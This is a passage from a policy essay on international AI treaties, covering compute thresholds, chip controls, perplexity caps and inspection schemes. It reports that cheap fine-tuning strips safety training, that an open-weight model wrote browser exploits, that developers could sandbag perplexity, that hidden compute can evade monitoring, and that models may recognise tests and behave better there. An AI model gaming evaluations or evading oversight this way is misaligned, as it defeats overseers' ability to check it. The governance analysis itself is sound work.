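Smugglers have evaded export controls on AI chips. Gomes reports that by December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 2% of what the 10²⁷ FLOP run needs today but about a seventh of the 36,000 H100s that could be enough two years later. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000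 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Such a wide range shows that outsiders can't count chips accurately when both sellers and buyers want to hide them.

American policy has also been unsteady. In the same month as the smuggling announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A treaty would need rules that traders could expect to last longer.

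In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Gomes sees this as a sign that controls cannot prevent capable models. But DeepSeek trained the underlying model on chips that Nvidia had sold to China legally before the rules tightened, so R1 supports the point about efficiency more than it shows that chip controls fail. A treaty would also differ from the present controls because the buyer's government would support it, at least officially, and could search warehouses and prosecute importers.

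### Training in many places, and computing after training

A developer could divide a training run among several sites to avoid attention. Chips in a normal run exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo that reduces this need by letting each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In their tests it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

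The company Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁷, so it does not show that the method would work for a secret frontier run. But a frontier run would not have to be spread so widely. Ten sites of 45 MW would be enough today, and ten of 5 MW could be enough in two years if efficiency triples each year. An agreement that covered only large sites would miss these, but a registry of chips would still show that one owner had a great many.

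Limits on training also leave out the computation used to run a model. Since late 2024 developers have improved results by having models reason at length before answering, which takes more computation for each question. A cluster that has finished training a model can also run many copies of it. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. If the 320,000 chips work at a tenth of their training speed, they can produce 64 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 1.3 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. If the danger comes from a large number of capable agents working together, the size of the training run measures only part of that danger.

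FLOP counts can also understate how quickly this capacity is growing. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites.

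### Weights that anyone can copy

Only making a model requires scarce resources, because copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. States could agree to guard the weights of their most capable models, but they could not account for them as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, because stealing a copy leaves the original in place.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models can now cause harm. In an experiment reported by Bogaart and colleagues, one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

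Users can also remove the safeguards. Gomes cites research by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of further training were enough to undo a model's safety training. That is far too little training to reach a compute threshold. The researchers also succeeded with a closed model, through its developer's customisation service, so keeping weights secret does not prevent users from removing safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still refuse a customer or withdraw the service, which is not possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

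Gomes argues that open weights should not be restricted unless there is an alternative, because countries with few chips depend on open models and users would move to places that nobody supervises. Smuggling shows that some buyers evade controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff used banned chatbots, but that survey is about office rules. Neither shows that restrictions increase the total risk. Gomes would build the checks into the chips themselves, which would not help with the millions already sold without them.

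A treaty's limits therefore have to apply before a model is released. Controlling chips afterwards can restrict how many copies people run, but not who has the model.

### Counting capability instead

If compute is an unreliable sign of what a model can do, negotiators could try to limit capability directly. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. But a test can only reveal abilities that someone thought to look for. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger. They would instead use them to decide how far to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve.

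In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a different measure. On 22 November its chief scientist, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model gives each possible next token a probability. For every token in a text it has not seen, take the probability *p* that it gave to the correct one, and average the results:

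loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Developers measure the score after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each one until they can monitor models well enough. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70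 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the recent pace, a developer would cross that range in about seven weeks.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the measure on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

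Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by attempting tasks and getting feedback. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), a loss-based limit would give developers a reason to push that stage harder, despite its own safety problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index.

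Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would leave out. It models the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from their perplexity and release date. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the result also held for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because these developers had no cap to make up for by improving their models in other ways.

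Comparing different developers' models is a smaller difficulty. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly said such an adjustment was easy.

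Cheating would be harder to prevent. Developers normally want good scores, but under a cap they would gain from a bad one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that assigns a probability of zero to every token containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had suppressed. It could also be unclear whether some new training methods were cheating.

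Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that developers make but do not use. A company could stay under the cap for a year while improving its algorithms, then leave the agreement and advance quickly. Its methods could also be stolen by someone not bound by the cap. NPT members can similarly accumulate enriched uranium and then withdraw. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if an outside body judges compliance, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows, and developers could add other limits later. That seems right for companies that want the limit to work. An agreement between rival states would be fragile, since the state with the most hidden improvements would gain most from leaving.

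Counting the effort put into new methods would address this more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. If a company stayed under a perplexity cap but moved half its chips into research on better algorithms, the compute figures would show the change, provided the company reported them honestly. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can check its figures.

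## Could inspectors check AI training without learning secrets?

A rival government would not trust a developer's own compute figures, so it would want inspectors in the data centre. Those inspectors might also learn about military work, commercial secrets and the methods behind the country's best models. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would require each country to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and would forbid such runs without monitoring. Both could keep building more capable models, but each would get early warning of what the other was training.

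Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, which 320,000 H100s would take about 90 days to reach. Inspectors would need to know where the relevant chips are and whether they were used only for what their owners declared. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this.

| Check | What goes in | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site visits | Sales records and serial numbers | How many chips each site has | What the chips compute | Simple to do, but nobody has the authority |
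| Chip logs and re-run samples | Traces of the weights, and training records | Whether a run matches its declaration | Weights, data and settings, if the re-run is secure | A design that still needs research |
| Network recorders | Traces of all data entering and leaving a cluster | Whether the developer's later account is genuine | The data itself | Early research |
| Cryptographic proofs | A commitment to one model | That an answer came from that model | The weights | A slow prototype, not for training |
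| Satellite and power data | Images and electricity readings | Where large sites are and roughly how busy | The kind of work | Good for finding sites, poor for measuring compute |
| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Reports from staff and spies | Undeclared projects | Depends on the source | Intelligence works now; staff would need protection |

### Finding the chips

The few companies that make AI chips could start a register by recording each chip's serial number and first buyer. Owners would report later sales, and inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the register. The inspectors would learn each site's location and capacity, but not what its chips were computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats this tracking as essential because checks on declared chips cannot reveal a training run on undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU*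 (2026), a survey of verification methods, adds that an agreement must specify which types of chip it covers. The survey leaves open whether someone could break the rules using ordinary processors or the graphics chips in gaming computers.

Governments may never find some of the chips sold before a register existed. The owner of 20,000 unregistered H100s would need almost four years to complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run. But better algorithms might cut the necessary compute ninefold within two years, and the same chips could then get the same result in about five months.

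### Checking a run without seeing the model

Shavit's scheme for checking declared chips relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The scheme works as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and logs it.
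2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the hashes of the logged weights. For each one, the developer supplies a hash of the matching training record.
4. The developer and the inspectors re-run part of the training under secure conditions, to check that it produces the weights that the chip logged.

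A developer could not pass off a forbidden training run as a harmless one, because repeating the training described in the false record would produce different weights. Shavit assumes an opponent that has a government's resources and will cheat only if it can still appear to comply.

Inspectors need to sample only a few chips to find one used in a very large training run. If a country has 2 million registered H100s and a secret run uses 320,000 of them, a random sample of 14 chips has a 91% chance of including at least one that took part. If better algorithms reduce the run to 36,000 chips, inspectors need to sample 127 for a 90% chance.

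Re-running the training takes more compute. Suppose the record divides a run into 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Inspectors who re-run 45 stretches have a 90% chance of hitting a false one, using 4.5% of the original compute. If only one stretch is false, they have to re-run 900 for the same chance. Chips can also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Inspectors would have to allow for these small differences without allowing ones large enough to hide cheating.

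The secrets are most exposed during the re-run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Shavit suggests doing the re-run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because a purely mathematical proof would take too much computation. Re-running 4.5% of our example in 90 days would occupy about 14,000 H100s. That cluster would at least briefly hold the data and weights of both rivals' best models, making it an obvious target for spies.

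The scheme could support rules on more than the amount of compute, because inspectors could also check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, or how the model scored on agreed tests. It would not catch small amounts of extra training on an existing model, or the copying of weights. Shavit presents the scheme as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and three years later *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates proofs of training as needing research and development. The same survey describes a stricter idea, in which a large run could start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Nobody has built a prototype of this, and it is unclear what would happen if a party did not respond, since a rival could then block a run by staying silent.

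Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so China might suspect that the logging software was also being used to spy for Washington. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traces of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without any processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could then check a developer's account of its work against the traces. The traces would not show whether the work was allowed, and the method cannot find an undeclared cluster.

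Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let inspectors check a computation without re-running it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a company commit to one model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve covers running a model, not training one, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. If proofs of training had the same overhead, proving a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Re-running samples of the training takes far less computation for now, but proofs may become practical sooner for checking which models a company offers to the public than for checking training.

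### Watching from outside

Satellites can photograph a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's permission. Cold War treaties protected this kind of monitoring. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 in a database at Uppsala University. They found ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, and seven that forbade concealment. All 17 were in agreements between two parties.

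Electricity readings are a poor guide to what a site has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the power use of Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work the readings could not rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could exceed the machine's entire declared capacity. With the tightest extra restrictions, including a right to re-run the declared work, it fell to about 6% of that capacity. If the result carried over to H100s, 6% of a site with 320,000 of them would equal about 19,000 chips.

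People may detect secret training that instruments miss. A frontier training run involves many engineers, any of whom could report it. Intelligence agencies can look for unexplained chip purchases or construction. Baker finds that the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to locate secret nuclear sites. The accusation is then more credible with the backing of IAEA inspectors than it would be from a rival's spies alone. But a government can frighten or imprison its own engineers, and intelligence can be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

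*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four colleagues, combines these methods in six layers. One is inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistle-blower programmes. If three checks worked independently and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one caught it. They would not be independent if the violation took place at a site unknown to inspectors, because every check at declared sites would miss it.

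### The case from nuclear arms control

Baker argued in 2023 that, with preparation, verifying an AI treaty would pose only difficulties that states had already handled with nuclear weapons. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their missile bases. Baker also cites an IAEA report of no known substantiated leaks of inspection data since 1970. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting large data centres would cost no more than the inspections states already accept for nuclear plants.

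Governments also managed the lack of precedent for nuclear inspections by starting with limited ones. The first international inspections covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI early, with the authority to expand it, while engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets.

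The nuclear record supports starting inspections early and then strengthening them. The strongest system in each field has no known major failure, but a weaker predecessor of the current IAEA system missed several weapons programmes.

| System | What it detected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections without the Additional Protocol | North Korea's undeclared plutonium | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; weapons research in Yugoslavia; suspicious purchases by South Korea |
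| IAEA inspections with the Additional Protocol | Traces of uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran | Nothing major known |
| INF, START I and New START | A Russian missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty | Nothing major known |
| Nuclear test sensors | All six of North Korea's known tests | Nothing known since the network began; a possible test in 1979 came earlier |

The negotiators of the older IAEA agreements expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and thought states would never accept far-reaching inspections. After the agencies missed secret sites in Iraq, the IAEA had to persuade states one by one to accept the Additional Protocol. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres could likewise miss secret ones.

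A clean record can also mean few states have tried to cheat. Baker knows of no state that has tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a plant under full IAEA inspection, and Iran is the only known serious test of the Additional Protocol.

Baker's argument also has a weakness. It relies on whichever nuclear system coped with each difficulty, but no nuclear system faced all of them at once. The IAEA inspects civilian industry across whole countries, mostly in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia inspected each other's military bases and missile factories. An AI agreement would send a rival's inspectors into data centres that matter to both the economy and the armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it allows inspections of chemical plants in rival states, but those plants are not where the two leading powers are competing for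 an advantage.

### How monitoring can breed more doubt

Daley doubts that better technology alone will solve the problem, because secrecy, uncertainty and demands for access reinforce one another. Like Coe and Vaynman, Daley starts from the danger that inspections help an enemy. A country that fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data will supply less of it, which makes the rival less certain that the country is complying. The agreement's opponents in the rival country then cite that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the first country more afraid of spying.

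AI could make this worse. A monthly report of only the number of chips in use might reveal when a laboratory starts its major experiments or how often its hardware fails, especially if analysts compared it with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. A country would also have to consider what more capable AI systems might infer from the same records years later. Countries could therefore be less willing to accept monitoring that detects more cheating.

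Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had recorded, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a government. Daley also wants the two sides to test detection methods together before they settle their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the ban on nuclear tests, though it took them two decades.

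Inspectors would also need to check training runs while they were still going on. If inspectors read chip logs every three months, a 90-day run could begin just after one visit and finish before the next, and someone might have copied the model by then.

Daley's loop describes the test-ban talks of 1963 well, but it is not inevitable. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first SALT talks but later accepted them in the INF Treaty, helped by a device at the factory gate that checked one fact about a missile and revealed little else. Baker and Daley differ mainly over whether engineers can build an equivalent for AI that a hostile government would trust. Engineers seem more likely to succeed for a narrow question, such as whether a group of chips spent more than 10²⁷ FLOP on one model, than for questions about how the model works.

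### Borrowing the IAEA's methods

Some checks expose hardly any secrets. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec rates each counterpart on its technical difficulty, whether it needs international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start, and discusses three in detail.

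| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents and shipping records | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports from states | Developers' reports on compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because developers have to agree |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because some authority has to be able to demand it |

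The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility, and analysts spend up to an hour a day correcting it. A similar database for AI would cost little, but Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could set up a tool, not how well it would detect cheating. Governments won't announce training runs they want to hide, and developers can leave embarrassing facts out of voluntary reports.

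Public information is more useful when inspectors can compare it with declarations, as the IAEA does. A site with 50,000 H100s would draw about 70 MW. If a company declared that many but had contracted for 450 MW of electricity, inspectors would have reason to ask why.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would rely mainly on such remote evidence. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud services, which rent out computing power. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and make further visits when a member state asked or the data looked suspicious. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have tended not to request them when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

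In the treaties studied, inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the treaty parties did. This is evidence of what states have accepted, but not of what works best.

Automatic inspections would also need a very low rate of false alarms. If the inspectorate monitored 1,000 data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would make about ten needless visits a month, each of which might expose secrets. Finding suitable inspectors would be difficult too. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

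An agreement between two powers might get closer inspections than a global one. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether inspections were automatic. The three highest scores all went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by START I with 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has nearly 190 members, got 19. Agreements with many parties had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. The scores depend on how much weight the researchers gave each feature. For AI, the researchers expect reporting rules to be much easier to agree on than deep access to models and training data.

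### Compute is easier to check than safety

Inspectors could confirm every figure about a training run and still not know whether the model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. No accepted measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Developers test whether models deceive people or resist control, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to pass the tests.

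Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what inspectors would have to judge. Part of it concerns misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also lists ways it might be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and behave better as a result.

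METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their brief review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

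More access did not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A treaty that attached consequences to such a threshold could lead to long disputes even if both sides were honest.

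METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could still see that evidence and publish its main conclusions. A treaty body could work the same way, but each government would have to accept conclusions about its rival without seeing the evidence for them.

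An agreement could instead require developers to do specified safety tests during a declared run, without asking inspectors to decide whether the model was safe. Inspectors could use proofs like FlashProve's to check that the test answers came from the declared model, not a better-behaved substitute. They still could not tell whether the model would behave the same way outside the tests.

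## Why would states join an AI agreement, and what would hold them to it?

Inspectors can tell governments that a state has broken a rule, but they can't punish that state or make it accept the rule in the first place. The nuclear, ozone and climate agreements drew states in with technology, trade limits, money, security guarantees and easy terms. Some of these inducements would work less well for AI.

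### What could an agreement offer?

The NPT promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could offer its members chips, or the use of frontier models over the internet. Model access is safer for the supplier, because the customer never holds the weights and the developer can cut it off in seconds. A country keeps a reactor once it has one, and Kaplow and Brown found that states that had received help with nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons. But a government may not want its hospitals and tax offices to depend on a foreign company. Model access is also worth only the difference between what members and outsiders get, and most countries can already buy access to frontier models or download open-weight ones for free.

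Trade limits would widen that difference, as those in the ozone treaty did. AI chips suit this approach better than fossil fuels do, because a few allied countries control their production and a ban on selling them would leave most other trade unaffected. A few companies with very large sales would bear the cost, and they would lobby against the ban. A long ban would also give outsiders more reason to build their own chips.

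Poorer states might need less money than they did under the ozone treaty, since few have any frontier training to give up. A fund could instead pay them to report large data centres and turn away developers trying to escape other countries' rules. But rival donors would make it harder to attach conditions, because a government that can turn to China has less reason to accept strict terms from the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

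American protection helped persuade Japan and West Germany not to build nuclear weapons. The United States could similarly promise allies its best models and help against AI-driven cyberattacks if they did not train frontier models of their own. That might work for states that fear a third country, but it can't work between the United States and China, because each wants protection from the other. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, also doubts that Washington is still willing to make even small concessions to allies.

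Agreements that let members set their own pledges attract them by requiring little. Several frontier developers already publish safety policies of this kind, in which each company chooses which dangers to test for and how to respond. Pledges can help in an assurance game by showing each party what the others intend, but they don't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, so each party still gains by defecting.

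### Three bargains built on chips

The most detailed proposal would reward states for regulating AI by giving them access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would set standards for how governments supervise frontier training and check that they follow them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This rule is based on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

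The agreement would start with a register of chips, which Belfield thinks could run at first on reports from six companies. Auditors would then trace who was responsible for each chip, so the last recorded holder would be accountable if it went missing. Later chips would have built-in security features, including a way to confirm their location. A server would send the chip a puzzle that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Members would withhold chips from other states only in the last phase.

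The only suppliers that would have to take part are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so the controls would leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected. The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it.

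Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay for the website Lawfare, puts more weight on sharing benefits. The title recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which Eisenhower proposed the IAEA. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, stop non-members from undercutting them (mainly by controlling chips), and share AI's benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. The sharing would give countries with no AI industry a reason to want the scheme to last.

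A promise to share the benefits of AI can be as vague as the NPT's promise of peaceful technology, so the amount shared would matter. Even 1% of the world's AI chips would be a substantial gift, but it would also be enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so donors would probably prefer to keep the chips and give away computing time.

In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compare several ways of governing a technology with military uses and find only one multilateral form with a strong precedent. Under this form, which they call NPT+ (non-proliferation plus norms of use), a few states have the technology, keep it from others and accept norms about how they may use it. The main nuclear norm is against using the bomb in war, which nobody has done since 1945.

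This fits the nuclear record well, and it fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the superpowers colluded to restrain everyone else. For AI, it would leave the leading states free to keep developing more capable systems. A norm against use helps when the danger is that a leader will decide to use a weapon, but it offers little protection if developers lose control of a model during testing or a thief copies its weights.

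### Would this freeze a hierarchy?

All three schemes let some states develop frontier AI and require others to get permission. Belfield expects critics to call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair and arrogant, as they do the NPT, and thinks large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Such resentment can last for decades. In 2026, 58 years after the NPT opened for signature, states without nuclear weapons were still arguing over the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

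A state could at least cross Belfield's line by adopting the safeguards, whereas no country can become the sixth nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Export controls had already created a hierarchy, and the agreement would let countries rise in it. Poorer states could also have a say in the rules. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. A similar formula for AI would give most votes to countries outside the leading group.

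These replies are only convincing if the exporting countries meet the same standard. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). A scheme led by Washington might therefore require other countries to accept rules that Trump rejects at home. Trump also weakened the offer by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers for a share of the revenue. This made money the condition of access, and buyers who can pay have no reason to admit inspectors.

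### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. By July their governments were planning the first official AI talks of Trump's second term, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). But the leaders signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the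 first AI crisis*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

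The closest precedent for the channel comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to warn each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The first limits on their arsenals followed eight months later. These measures may have helped, but by the 1971 agreement negotiators had already been working on the limits for nearly two years, and no such negotiations accompany the AI channel.

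Competition continued while officials planned the talks. A few days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also called it an engine of growth and urged other countries to adopt it more widely. Neither leader is reported to have offered a limit on training or capability.

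Each side has reason to doubt the other's motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Soviet leaders similarly saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to protect an American lead. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks history also makes China reluctant to slow down. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying that China, which missed the industrial revolution and suffered a century of humiliation, "has absolutely no intention of missing it again".

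### Three reasons to expect failure

Leicht argues that the United States has little to gain from an agreement because it leads in frontier models, controls much of the chip supply, and could pass its own laws if it wanted safer AI. Such laws could address harm done by American models, but they can't stop a foreign developer from releasing weights that criminals then use against American banks, or from losing control of a system that spreads across borders. Whether preventing this is worth a concession depends on how dangerous the AI race is.

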